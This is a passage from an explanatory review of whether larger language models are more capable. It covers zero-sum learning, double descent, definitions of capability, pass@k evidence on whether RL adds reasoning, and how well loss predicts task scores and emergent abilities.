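Mircea and colleagues attribute the slowdown to "zero-sum learning", in which updates that improve predictions for some tokens worsen them for others. They measure how much of the change in loss cancels out. If the loss on one token falls by 1 and the loss on another rises by 0.9, the net change is 0.1 out of a total of 1.9, so about 95% cancels. During the slowdown this share rose from 50% to 95%, which by itself makes progress ten times slower, while the average size of the changes fell by only a third.

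Larger models had less cancellation after the bend, which agrees with the findings on rare tasks, but this accounts for only part of their advantage. The gap in loss between the 14-million and 472-million-parameter models was already 0.89 at the bend and 1.08 at the end of training. Most of the early lead appeared within the first 32 steps, when the slope of the loss was steeper in larger models.

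Cancellation also doesn't show that training has missed a better function. At the best function in a class, no small change can lower the average loss, so any improvement on some tokens is offset by higher loss on others. Mircea and colleagues hope that someone will find a way to reduce cancellation without adding parameters. If such a method also lowered the loss, it would be good evidence that small networks can represent better functions than they now learn.

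### Why a larger class need not generalise worse

A larger function class contains more functions that fit the training data but fail on all other data. Larger networks might therefore do worse on new data, and near a particular size they sometimes do.

Suppose someone fits a linear formula with p coefficients to 100 noisy measurements, using independent, normally distributed inputs. If p is below 100, there is one best fit. If p is above 100, infinitely many settings match the data exactly, and the usual method picks the one with the smallest coefficients. For noise with a variance of 1, the noise adds an average squared error of p/(99 − p) to new predictions when p is below 99, and 100/(p − 101) when p is above 101:

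| Coefficients | Error due to noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

The error on new data peaks when the formula has barely enough coefficients to match every measurement, because matching the noise then requires extreme values. With many more coefficients, less extreme values can match the measurements, and the error falls again. This pattern is called double descent, and *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran et al., 2020) reported it in neural networks.

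Double descent is weaker support for scaling than it may seem. The table leaves out the part of the true pattern that the formula misses. If all the inputs matter equally, a formula with p coefficients misses 1 − 100/p of the pattern once p is past the peak. That is 90% with 1,000 coefficients, so a very large formula may be no better overall than a small one. A well-chosen penalty on large coefficients can also remove the peak, which suggests that the fitting method partly causes it. And the peak arises when training continues until the network matches a fixed dataset, while language models are usually trained on most of their text only once. Huang and colleagues mention double descent only as a possible reason why large models might avoid overfitting very common tasks.

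A more general reason is that a random choice of weights is far more likely to produce some functions than others. Suppose one in 2¹⁰⁰ parameter settings (about 1 in 10³⁰) computes the right function, and someone draws settings at random until one fits 1,500 training examples. A setting that is wrong on more than 5% of inputs fits them all with a probability below 0.95¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³³. Settings that compute the right function are therefore at least a thousand times more common than inaccurate settings that fit the examples, so the chosen one is very likely to be accurate on new data. The number of parameters doesn't enter the calculation, so extra parameters do harm only if they reduce the share of settings that compute the right function.

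Randomly initialised transformers tend to compute simple functions. A function chosen at random from all yes-or-no functions of 100 bits has an average sensitivity of about 50, but Kövér and colleagues found that the average sensitivities of these transformers cluster near zero. The bias towards simple functions persisted after training. Transformers can still represent complicated functions, since some of the networks learned randomly assigned labels.

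Researchers disagree about how far this explains the success of large models. Training adjusts one setting step by step rather than drawing at random from all those that fit, so the calculation is at best an approximation. The preference for simple functions can also do harm. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that it makes transformers very good at learning from noisy data, but that they often fail to learn complex features when the data contain a shortcut. Huang and colleagues suggest that some memorising is useful, because a network that retains rare examples for longer is more likely to find the pattern they share.

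### What distillation and pruning can show

If small networks can represent what large ones learn, developers should be able to transfer what a large network has learned to a small one. In distillation, a developer trains a small student network to reproduce the outputs of a large teacher. Huang and colleagues cite distillation and other forms of post-training as evidence that small models can learn tasks they failed to learn in pretraining.

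This is good evidence about the tasks in question, but not about everything the teacher can do at once. Suppose the width-5 network from the earlier example teaches a width-4 student on the same mixture of tasks. The student has to leave out one of the teacher's five features, and leaving out the rare one still raises its average loss the least. If the developer gives it more examples of the rare task, the student learns that feature and drops the fourth common one. It then equals its teacher on a test of the rare task but does worse on average. To show that the teacher's size was unnecessary, a student would have to match the teacher's loss on the full range of text. A student that fell short would not prove that the size was necessary, because the student's training might be at fault.

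Developers prune a network by deleting many of its weights and checking how well the rest performs. The related lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large untrained network already contains a much smaller one that could learn the task by itself. Theorists have worked out how large a random network must be for some part of it to approximate a given trained network. On the lottery ticket view, extra width mainly improves the chance that some units start out close to a useful feature. Size would then help training find a good function that a smaller network could also represent.

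But the number of weights left after pruning understates what the network contains. A pruned network keeps its original width and depth, so it may lie outside the function class of a small, fully connected network with the same number of weights. The pattern of deletions also carries information. Specifying which tenth of the weights to keep takes about 4.7 bits per remaining weight, more than the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues found trained transformers could store.

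## What it means for a model to have a capability

Premise 4 of the argument from size to intelligence links lower loss to greater capability. Loss has an exact definition, but capability still has to be defined. A model that correctly adds 23 and 34 once may have guessed, and a model that gets the sum wrong might have answered correctly with a different prompt. A model's capability can therefore be defined as what it would reliably succeed at under stated conditions, not its score on one occasion. Philosophers and testing experts make this definition precise in different ways.

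### Success when the model "tries"

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin illustrate the need for reliability with an imaginary program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has some chance of writing any text, including a correct mathematical proof, but nobody would say it can prove theorems.

Reliable success isn't enough either. If someone told a model to output 57 whatever the question, it would get 23 + 34 right every time without doing any addition. A model may also do well on a benchmark because it memorised the answers. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known dataset for testing causal reasoning.

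Their solution is a conditional analysis. A model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries" to do X. A model counts as trying to add if adding is the best explanation of its output, whether or not it has intentions. One can test this by changing the question. Replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, while replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. The model with instructions to output 57 fails this test, because it would still output 57 when the sum is 58.

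Harding and Sharadin treat a language model as its architecture and parameters, and treat the prompt, sampling method and other software around it as background conditions. A model needs only one suitable set of conditions to have a capability, so a poor prompt can lower its score without removing the capability. An evaluator should therefore ask many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the answers where the model wasn't trying, and check whether the rest are reliably correct. To compare two models fairly, the evaluator should look for the best conditions for each, even if their prompts differ.

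The analysis has trouble with a model that never attempts a task. Suppose training stopped a model from ever attempting hate speech, under any prompt. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems natural to say that it has lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that some action leading to success be practically available to the model, and they measure availability by how likely the model is to perform that action.

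### Capability as a position on a scale

A different approach comes from educational testing. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, describe a capability as a hidden property of a system that explains and predicts its success, where more of the property always helps. A standard formula for the chance of success on a task is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

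where θ is the system's capability, b is the task's difficulty, and a determines how sharply success falls as tasks get harder. If θ is 2 and a is 1, the system succeeds on 88% of tasks with difficulty 0, 50% with difficulty 2, and 12% with difficulty 4. The quantity ν, which researchers fitted to reasoning problems of increasing size, is a capability in much the same sense. The evidence for a value of θ is the pattern of successes and failures over tasks of known difficulty, and a good value also predicts success on tasks outside the test.

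Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score measures capability only once someone has chosen a theory of what capability is. Most AI evaluators implicitly treat a score as true ability plus random error, which makes capability the average accuracy over the questions. The formula with ability θ and question difficulty b can give a different estimate. In Jo and Wilson's tests, a Qwen model had the same accuracy on two sets of questions but a lower estimated ability on the easier set. Other theories replace θ with a list of skills that each question requires. When Jo and Wilson added world knowledge to such a list, their estimates of the models' social reasoning rose markedly, even though the models' answers were the same, because a lack of knowledge could now explain some of the wrong answers.

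Different theories of a model's capability can summarise the same answers, but they can also predict different results on new questions. Evaluators can check those predictions, so the existence of several theories doesn't mean that capability is whatever an evaluator says it is.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, asks what makes a test a test of reasoning. On the psychologist Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test measures reasoning only if reasoning exists inside the model and causes the differences in test scores, which is hard to establish for anything so general. Freiesleben prefers an older account by Cronbach and Meehl, in which "reasoning" gets its meaning from its expected relations to other capabilities and to specific tasks. On this account, a high score on one benchmark is weak evidence of reasoning,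 and the evaluator also needs to show that the score rises and falls with scores on related tasks as the theory predicts.

### Performance and propensity

Performance is what a model does on a particular test. It depends on both capability and propensity, the system's tendency to behave in certain ways. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a system that prefers red things and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference leads to that mistake. In both cases, the system may be able to compare the amounts correctly. Too much or too little of a propensity can harm performance, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues model each task as having a range of suitable propensity values. Capability and propensity together predicted success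 better than either alone.

Safety training with RL from human feedback makes a model much less likely to produce hate speech, but a clever prompt or a little further training can bring it back. Harding and Sharadin infer that the feedback mostly changed how often the model tries to produce hate speech and left the capability in place. An external filter can block harmful outputs without changing the model. If the filter were perfect, the model would still have the capability, but the combined system would not. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes the system under test from its operational context, which includes tools, sampling temperature and inference budget.

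### One success in a thousand samples

Suppose a model solves problems of a certain kind once in a thousand attempts. Evaluators describe such cases with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.001, this gives:

| Attempts (k) | pass@k |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
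| 5,000 | 99.3% |

The model is too unreliable on a single attempt to count as having the capability. A system that combines 5,000 attempts with a program that recognises a correct solution is very reliable. Without that program, the user would have about five right answers among thousands of wrong ones and no way to find them. Such programs exist for formal proofs but not for business plans.

The number of attempts, k, also has to be realistic, because UNIFORM could solve almost anything if k had no limit. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, UNIFORM would produce a given ten-token answer about once in 10⁵¹ attempts.

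In practice, evaluators draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of k would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of eight samples is correct, pass@4 is 1 − 35/70, or 50%.

Training can raise a model's average pass@k over a set of problems for small k and lower it for large k. For example, a model that solves each of ten problems 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@256 of almost 100%. If training raises its success rate to 60% on seven of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other three, pass@1 rises to 42% but pass@256 falls to 70%.

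### Base models with many attempts

A pattern like this started a debate about RL. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL that rewards correct results. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, among others, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models generally overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

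In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones. The scores are percentages:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

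After the first 150 steps, further training mostly helped with problems the model had already practised. The fall in pass@256 was small at first and did not happen with every RL algorithm. With three of the six tested, the trained model scored slightly above the base model's 69.1% on the new problems.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made the models more likely to use ways of reasoning they already had, without adding new ones. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The base model was also fairly likely to write the trained model's solutions, although that check covered only two problems. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school-level problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. For 24 out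 of 25, at least one chain of thought was correct. By contrast, a model distilled from a stronger one consistently beat its base model, even with many attempts. The researchers left open whether larger-scale RL would do the same.

### Solutions the base model never produced

Several groups have since reported that RL can give a model abilities its base model lacked. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) cites a 2025 paper, ProRL, which argues that prolonged RL can train a model to solve some problems that the base model fails despite extensive sampling. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) describes a model that began with no success at retrosynthesis (working out how to make a molecule) and learned to give correct answers through RL alone.

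Abdulsalam and colleagues tested the idea in a setting where they could check every step. They trained a transformer from scratch on artificial rules for rewriting strings, such as shortening "ae" to "c" and "bc" to "a". The model had to reduce a string to a single symbol within 256 tokens, and the harder problems needed more single steps than would fit in that limit. On the two hardest levels, with 16 problems each, the base model solved none in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. The model had learned to combine rules, for instance by shortening "bae" to "a" in one step, although its pretraining text contained only single steps.

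The token limit partly explains this result, since a base model with more tokens might have solved some of the hard problems one step at a time. But even on the easiest level, where the ordinary solution fit within the limit, the base model still solved only 62.5% of the problems in 1,024 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. After RL, the model produced solutions in 16 attempts that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024.

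Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling average can hide new solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which puts pass@256 at practically 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so hurt its performance on other problems. Between 5 and 20 passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolvable.

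Some of these changes could be luck. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, 256 attempts have a 77% chance of all failing. Another 256 then have a 23% chance of at least one success, even if the model hasn't changed. Changing the training is a better test. When Chen and colleagues concentrated training on problems with few or no successes so far, pass@256 on the 2025 AIME rose from the base model's 53.3% to 63.3%. GRPO, a common RL algorithm, lowered it to 46.7%. But the AIME has only 30 problems, so the rise amounts to three. On three other benchmarks, their method equalled the base model or beat it by at most 0.4 points.

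*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports three problems from the 2025 AIME that Qwen3-4B solved only after a new form of RL. Neither the base model nor a version trained with GRPO solved them in 4,096 attempts, and both gave the new solutions a low probability. The newly trained model found 15 correct solutions to the three problems, or about one in 800 attempts. This is good evidence that RL can produce new solutions, but a user with one attempt would still almost always get a wrong answer.

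### When RL can find a solution

RL can only reward successes that occur. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models of 1.3 million to 85 million parameters in a puzzle world. The expected number of groups of attempts in which a rare action succeeded at least once predicted whether a model would learn it. When this number was about 35, the model had even odds of learning the action. If an action succeeds once in a thousand attempts and each group has eight attempts, about 0.8% of groups contain a success, so a run would need about 4,400 groups to reach even odds. For an action that succeeds once in a million attempts, it would need about 4.4 million.

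Larger models depend on early successes too. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) reports an experiment with physics problems that can lead a model to use the wrong formula. Qwen3-8B learned all 10 problem types that it initially answered correctly more than 10% of the time, but only 6 of the 32 that it initially answered correctly less than 0.5% of the time, and some of those rare correct answers were coincidences. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL raised accuracy on a geometry skill by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%, but accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that RL can teach a model to combine skills in new ways if it has first learned each skill separately.

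### Finishing before the tokens run out

Most users see a single answer, which the model has to complete within a token limit. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 published RL models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with their starting models, which had already learned to reason at length. Yang divided each change in pass@1 into three parts: finishing (answering before the tokens run out), reliability (being right once finished), and reach. Reach is the RL model's score on problems that the starting model finished but got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the starting model's score on problems that the RL model finished but got wrong in all eight.

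For example, suppose a starting model finishes half of its answers and gets 60% of those right, while the trained model finishes 80% and gets 65% of those right. The score rises from 30% to 52%. If reach is zero, 19.5 of the 22 points come from finishing more answers and 2.5 from greater reliability.

In Yang's comparison, finishing accounted for 82% of the change under tight limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Where the starting models had enough tokens, most of the gain came from reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. For ProRL v2, a successor to the model in the ProRL paper, finishing accounted for the whole gain on physics at the token limit used in its training.

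Raising the token limit can have much the same effect as training. Yang selected problems on which RL had helped models finish and score higher with a limit of 4,000 tokens. At that limit, the trained models averaged 0.68 on these problems and the starting models averaged 0.44. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 0.80.

Yang's result comes from eight attempts, too few to show what a model would find in a thousand, so it doesn't rule out the rare new solutions in the other experiments. The findings are largely compatible. Standard RL makes models much more reliable on problems they could sometimes solve, but often makes them lose the ability to solve others. It can also produce new solutions, especially when researchers design the training for that purpose, but on public benchmarks the clearest cases so far are a handful of problems.

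### Brief fine-tuning, tools and chains of thought

Suppose a model fails at a task but succeeds after fine-tuning on a hundred examples. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its parameters, so they count the fine-tuned model as a new one. They accept its success as indirect evidence that the original already had the capability, provided the fine-tuning used very little compute. On the difficulty-scale account, an evaluator estimates θ separately for each version, and the original's θ doesn't depend on what further training could do.

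A model might reliably solve a problem after writing a 10,000-token chain of thought but fail when it has to answer immediately. Harding and Sharadin's analysis implies that this model has the capability, since one suitable set of conditions is enough. For comparing models, it is more useful to say that the model has the capability with a 10,000-token chain of thought but not when it answers immediately, because a chain of thought can enlarge the set of functions that the same weights compute.

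Tools make it less clear what counts as part of the model. A model that passes long multiplications to a calculator doesn't multiply, though it must recognise when to use the calculator and enter the right numbers. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating a piece of surrounding software as part of the model if it stays the same in every evaluation. By that standard, a model that always has the calculator can multiply, even if the network alone can't.

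### Whether the capability was already there

RL doesn't change a model's parameter count or function class, but in Yue and colleagues' experiment it raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on new problems from 10.2% to 28.3% with one attempt. Capability is therefore a property of the learned function and the conditions of use together, and can't be inferred from the parameter count or the function class. In the physics experiments, Qwen3.5-27B never solved five of the problem types. A model a third of its size solved two of those five, though this may be chance because sampling was limited.

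The claim that RL only revealed a capability the base model already had is trivially true if it means that the base model's function class contains the trained function, as it also does for the same network with random weights before any training. The claim is also trivial if it means that the base model gives every correct answer some probability above zero, since even UNIFORM does that.

The objection is more interesting if it means the base model finds the solution in a realistic number of attempts. Yue and colleagues' evidence supports this for most of the problems they studied. But a model that needs a thousand attempts and a checker is less capable on a single attempt than one that gets the answer right the first time. If capability means reliable success under stated conditions, RL has increased it.

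*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains that improving a model's existing skills can also let it solve problems that were out of reach. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It completes all 20 about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model completes the whole solution 12% of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but an evaluator who gave it 1,024 attempts at the whole problem would almost certainly have seen no success.

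Pass@k also measures only whether a model solves a problem, so it can miss changes in how the model solves it. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models could solve problems whose solutions had a structure absent from their training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in RL but a clear one by the end. RL may have created these features or given existing ones a new use.

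It may be better to ask how close a model is to having a capability. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how hard a capability is to bring out by the compute that fine-tuning needs. By that measure, a base model that needs a few hundred steps of RL is close, while the same network with random weights would first need all of pretraining.

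## Whether lower loss brings new abilities

Pretraining lowers a model's average loss on text, but people use models for tasks such as answering exam questions and writing code. Premise 4 of the argument from size to intelligence is that lower loss brings greater capability. This could mean that task scores improve as loss falls or, more boldly, that lower loss gives models abilities that weaker models don't have at all.

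### Predicting task scores from loss

Developers would like to forecast a large model's task scores from cheap experiments. They train some small models, plot each one's score against its loss on held-out text (text they kept out of training), and extend the curve. In the simplest case the points fit

score = a × e^(cL) + b

where L is the loss and a, b and c are constants. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found such a pattern in only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, fluctuated widely or showed no trend. A sudden jump is still an improvement, so lower loss helped on more than 39% of the tasks. It just didn't help in a way that anyone could have extrapolated.

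The choice of held-out text also matters. Researchers comparing models trained on different collections of text need to measure loss on a common text, and there is no obvious right choice. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage. At a given loss, the RedPajama models scored higher when loss was measured on C4 text, but the C4 models scored higher when it was measured on code in 100 programming languages. This is probably because RedPajama contains more code, so training on it lowers the loss on code without helping much with CoQA.

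Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers set up the tests. Ten tasks appeared in two studies, and scores on three of them followed different patterns in the two studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the study that offered fewer answer choices, but followed a clean curve in the other. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The 39% therefore depends on current testing practice as well as on the models.

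### Equal loss on the same training data

Loss is a much better guide when the training text stays the same. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. They changed one feature of the training at a time and compared loss on ordinary text with loss on tasks. In each case the points roughly followed

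task loss = K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that a model can reach with that training data. Changing the model's size, the length of text it could read or the optimiser settings had almost no effect on this curve. Changing the architecture or the way of splitting text into tokens usually moved it slightly, while changing the training text moved it a lot.

Some of their results for models of about 420 million parameters illustrate both points. Llama is a transformer and Mamba is a recurrent design. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and the Pile is a broader mixture. All the figures are losses, so lower is better:

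| Model and training text | FineWeb-Edu text | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.01 | 5.27 | 2.14 |
| Llama, FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.02 | 5.73 | 2.24 |
| Mamba, C4 | 3.31 | 2.94 | 6.34 | 5.04 |
| Mamba, the Pile | 3.32 | 3.23 | 6.07 | 4.51 |

The first two models have very different architectures but the same loss on text. They perform alike on most of the tasks, though they differ by 0.46 on the school science questions of ARC-Easy. The last two have almost the same loss on FineWeb-Edu text, but the one trained on C4 did better on HellaSwag, a test about everyday situations, and the one trained on the Pile did better on the two exams.

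These figures measure only the loss on the right answer. A model can double the probability of the right answer and still assign a higher probability to a wrong one, so its task loss can improve while its accuracy doesn't. For example, Mamba's loss on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, followed the formula well, but its accuracy never rose above chance.

The rule that equal loss on the same data means equal performance also has exceptions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite work by Saunshi and colleagues in which gradually deepening a model during training changed the relationship between loss and accuracy. Olmo Hybrid may be another. It needed 35% fewer tokens than the transformer to reach the same loss and 49% fewer to reach the same MMLU score, which suggests that the hybrid scored higher on MMLU when the two had equal loss.

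In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call the rule the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and rely on it to argue that small experiments on loss are informative about capability. They assume the rule without testing it, so their paper isn't independent evidence for it.

### Which skills a given loss buys

Training data matters because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand comes from worked mathematics. A model that lowers its loss on those tokens by 0.5 lowers its average loss by only 0.0005, and a slight improvement on other text could lower it by the same amount. If a developer raises the share of mathematics to one token in ten, the same improvement in mathematics lowers the average by 0.05, so training will favour mathematics much more strongly.

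In the earlier example of common and rare tasks, a small change to the mixture helped the rare task as much as a wider network would have. Better-chosen data is also one reason a small recent model can outperform a much larger one from a few years earlier. The difference need not come from a larger function class or even from a lower loss on general web text. Premise 4 can also remain true on average even if each further reduction in loss adds very little to the skills people want, as in the earlier argument about gossip and research mathematics.

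### Small gaps and flat scores

Differences in average loss between models may become very small. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer who spends $1,000 on every model with one who starts at $1,000 and increases spending 3.57-fold each year. Both benefit equally from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. For a model trained with C operations, they use the formula

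L = 1,070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

With their growth rates, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. It falls to 0.09 after ten years, even though the richer developer is by then spending more than 300,000 times as much as the other. They estimate that an ideal observer would then need about 30 tokens of ordinary text to tell, with 95% confidence, which model predicts better, and about 220 tokens after twenty years.

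Gundlach and colleagues infer that the models' capabilities will converge, assuming that most capabilities improve steadily as loss falls. But they acknowledge that models with almost the same average loss can differ greatly in ability, for example at elementary arithmetic. If arithmetic matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 3 to 0.1, the average falls by only about 0.0003. Long tasks also magnify small differences, because a model has to get every step right. In their calculations, the richer developer's advantage lasts longer on tasks with more steps.

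Loss can also fall a long way without any gain in accuracy. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) tested OPT models, an older family of transformers, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. On mathematics questions from MMLU, the loss fell by 31% while accuracy stayed between 19% and 20%. On simple arithmetic, however, accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31%. Marín found the same pattern in Pythia, another older family, and interprets it as a ceiling on tasks that need knowledge.

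The evidence for such a ceiling is weak. The test used only 250 mathematics questions, an odd choice for measuring factual knowledge. The proposed limit of 20% is also below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the models may have had trouble with the multiple-choice format. In a separate experiment in the same paper, two of the OPT models scored 50% and 44% on MMLU questions, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit of 20%. Gundlach and colleagues fitted MMLU scores for a wider range of models with a curve that levels off only at 80%. Marín's result shows that loss on the right answer can fall without accuracy rising, but it doesn't establish a limit for transformers.

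One response to these problems is to use the losses on individual tokens instead of their average. Two models can have the same average loss because one is slightly better on many tokens and the other much better on a few. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to forecast a language model's task scores from the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 individual tokens and its scores earlier in training. Over 66 tasks, the network's forecasts were wrong by 1.99 percentage points on average. Standard curves based on average loss were wrong by 3.56 points, even though they used the true later loss rather than a prediction of it.

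Most of that improvement seems to come from the earlier scores. On ten well-known benchmarks, the mean error was 3.6 points for the standard curves, 2.1 for a network given only the earlier scores, and 1.8 for the one also given the token probabilities. A network given earlier scores and average probabilities did worse, at 2.8. Individual token losses therefore contain some information that is lost in the average, but a model's record on a task is more useful for forecasting its later scores on that task than its loss on general text.

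### When the metric creates the jump

The bolder reading of premise 4 became prominent in 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues described many "emergent abilities" of language models. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin quote a definition in which such an ability is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and object that it is too broad. Children can't hold a conversation at birth but can a few years later, so by this definition nearly every human ability is emergent.

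In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter definition: an emergent ability must appear sharply, and its appearance must be hard to predict. They argued that many apparent cases were a "mirage" created by the choice of metric. A model's performance on each token can improve steadily while its score on whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right with the same probability, and errors are independent:

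| Accuracy per token | Average errors in ten tokens | All ten correct |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.0 | 3% |
| 90% | 1.0 | 35% |
| 97% | 0.3 | 74% |

The number of errors falls steadily, but the share of perfect answers rises from almost nothing to about three-quarters, because the exact-match score is the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. With 20 questions, a model that answers perfectly 3% of the time will more likely than not score zero.

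Schaeffer and colleagues found this effect in the GPT models' arithmetic. When they replaced exact accuracy with the number of tokens that needed to change to correct the answer, the sudden improvements became gradual. They also produced apparent emergence in image models by choosing a strict enough metric.

This explains why some abilities seem to appear suddenly, but the abilities are still real. Someone who needs the correct sum gets little benefit from an answer with three wrong digits. If capability means reliable success, the model with 70% accuracy per token can't do these sums and the one with 97% comes much closer. Scale has added an ability to produce whole answers by improving an existing ability to produce single tokens, so the two descriptions are compatible. But because of the metric effect, a sudden rise in the score doesn't show that something equally sudden happened inside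 the model.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Some jumps remain under a gentler metric. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, cite Schaeffer and colleagues as finding that 8% of the tasks with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, remained emergent. Their own explanation is based on chance differences between training runs. Researchers usually train one model of each size, but two models of the same size can turn out differently if they are trained with different random seeds. The seed is the number that starts the computer's random choices, and it determines a model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data.

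Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models generalising well to the longer numbers and others badly. The share of successful runs grew gradually as models got larger, but the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success once the successful cluster became the larger one.

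For example, suppose 30% of runs succeed at one size, 45% at the next, 60% at the next and 75% at the largest. If someone trains one model of each size, the most likely pattern is two failures followed by two successes, which looks like a threshold between the second and third sizes. With other seeds, the jump could come earlier or later. Averaging over many seeds would show a steady rise.

Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, which changes continuously with the model's probabilities. The two clusters were still there, so scoring answers as right or wrong can't have created them. Clusters alone don't show that an ability is indivisible.

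There was also a real threshold, at a smaller size than the one where most runs began to succeed. One-layer models never generalised to longer numbers, however wide they were, although they were perfect on the lengths they were trained on. When Zhao and colleagues varied the depth, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, which they interpret as the minimum capacity for the task. With fewer layers, the function class may lack a suitable function, or training may just never find it. Once there are three layers, the class must contain one, because some runs reached it. Further scaling makes success more likely, and a larger function class is no longer needed to explain that improvement.

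The evidence from real language models is more limited, because training a large model 80 times would be too expensive. Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller models split into a group that scored near 0% and a group that scored at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. All 80 of the larger models scored around 25% or higher. When the questions made up more than 20%, all the smaller models did too.

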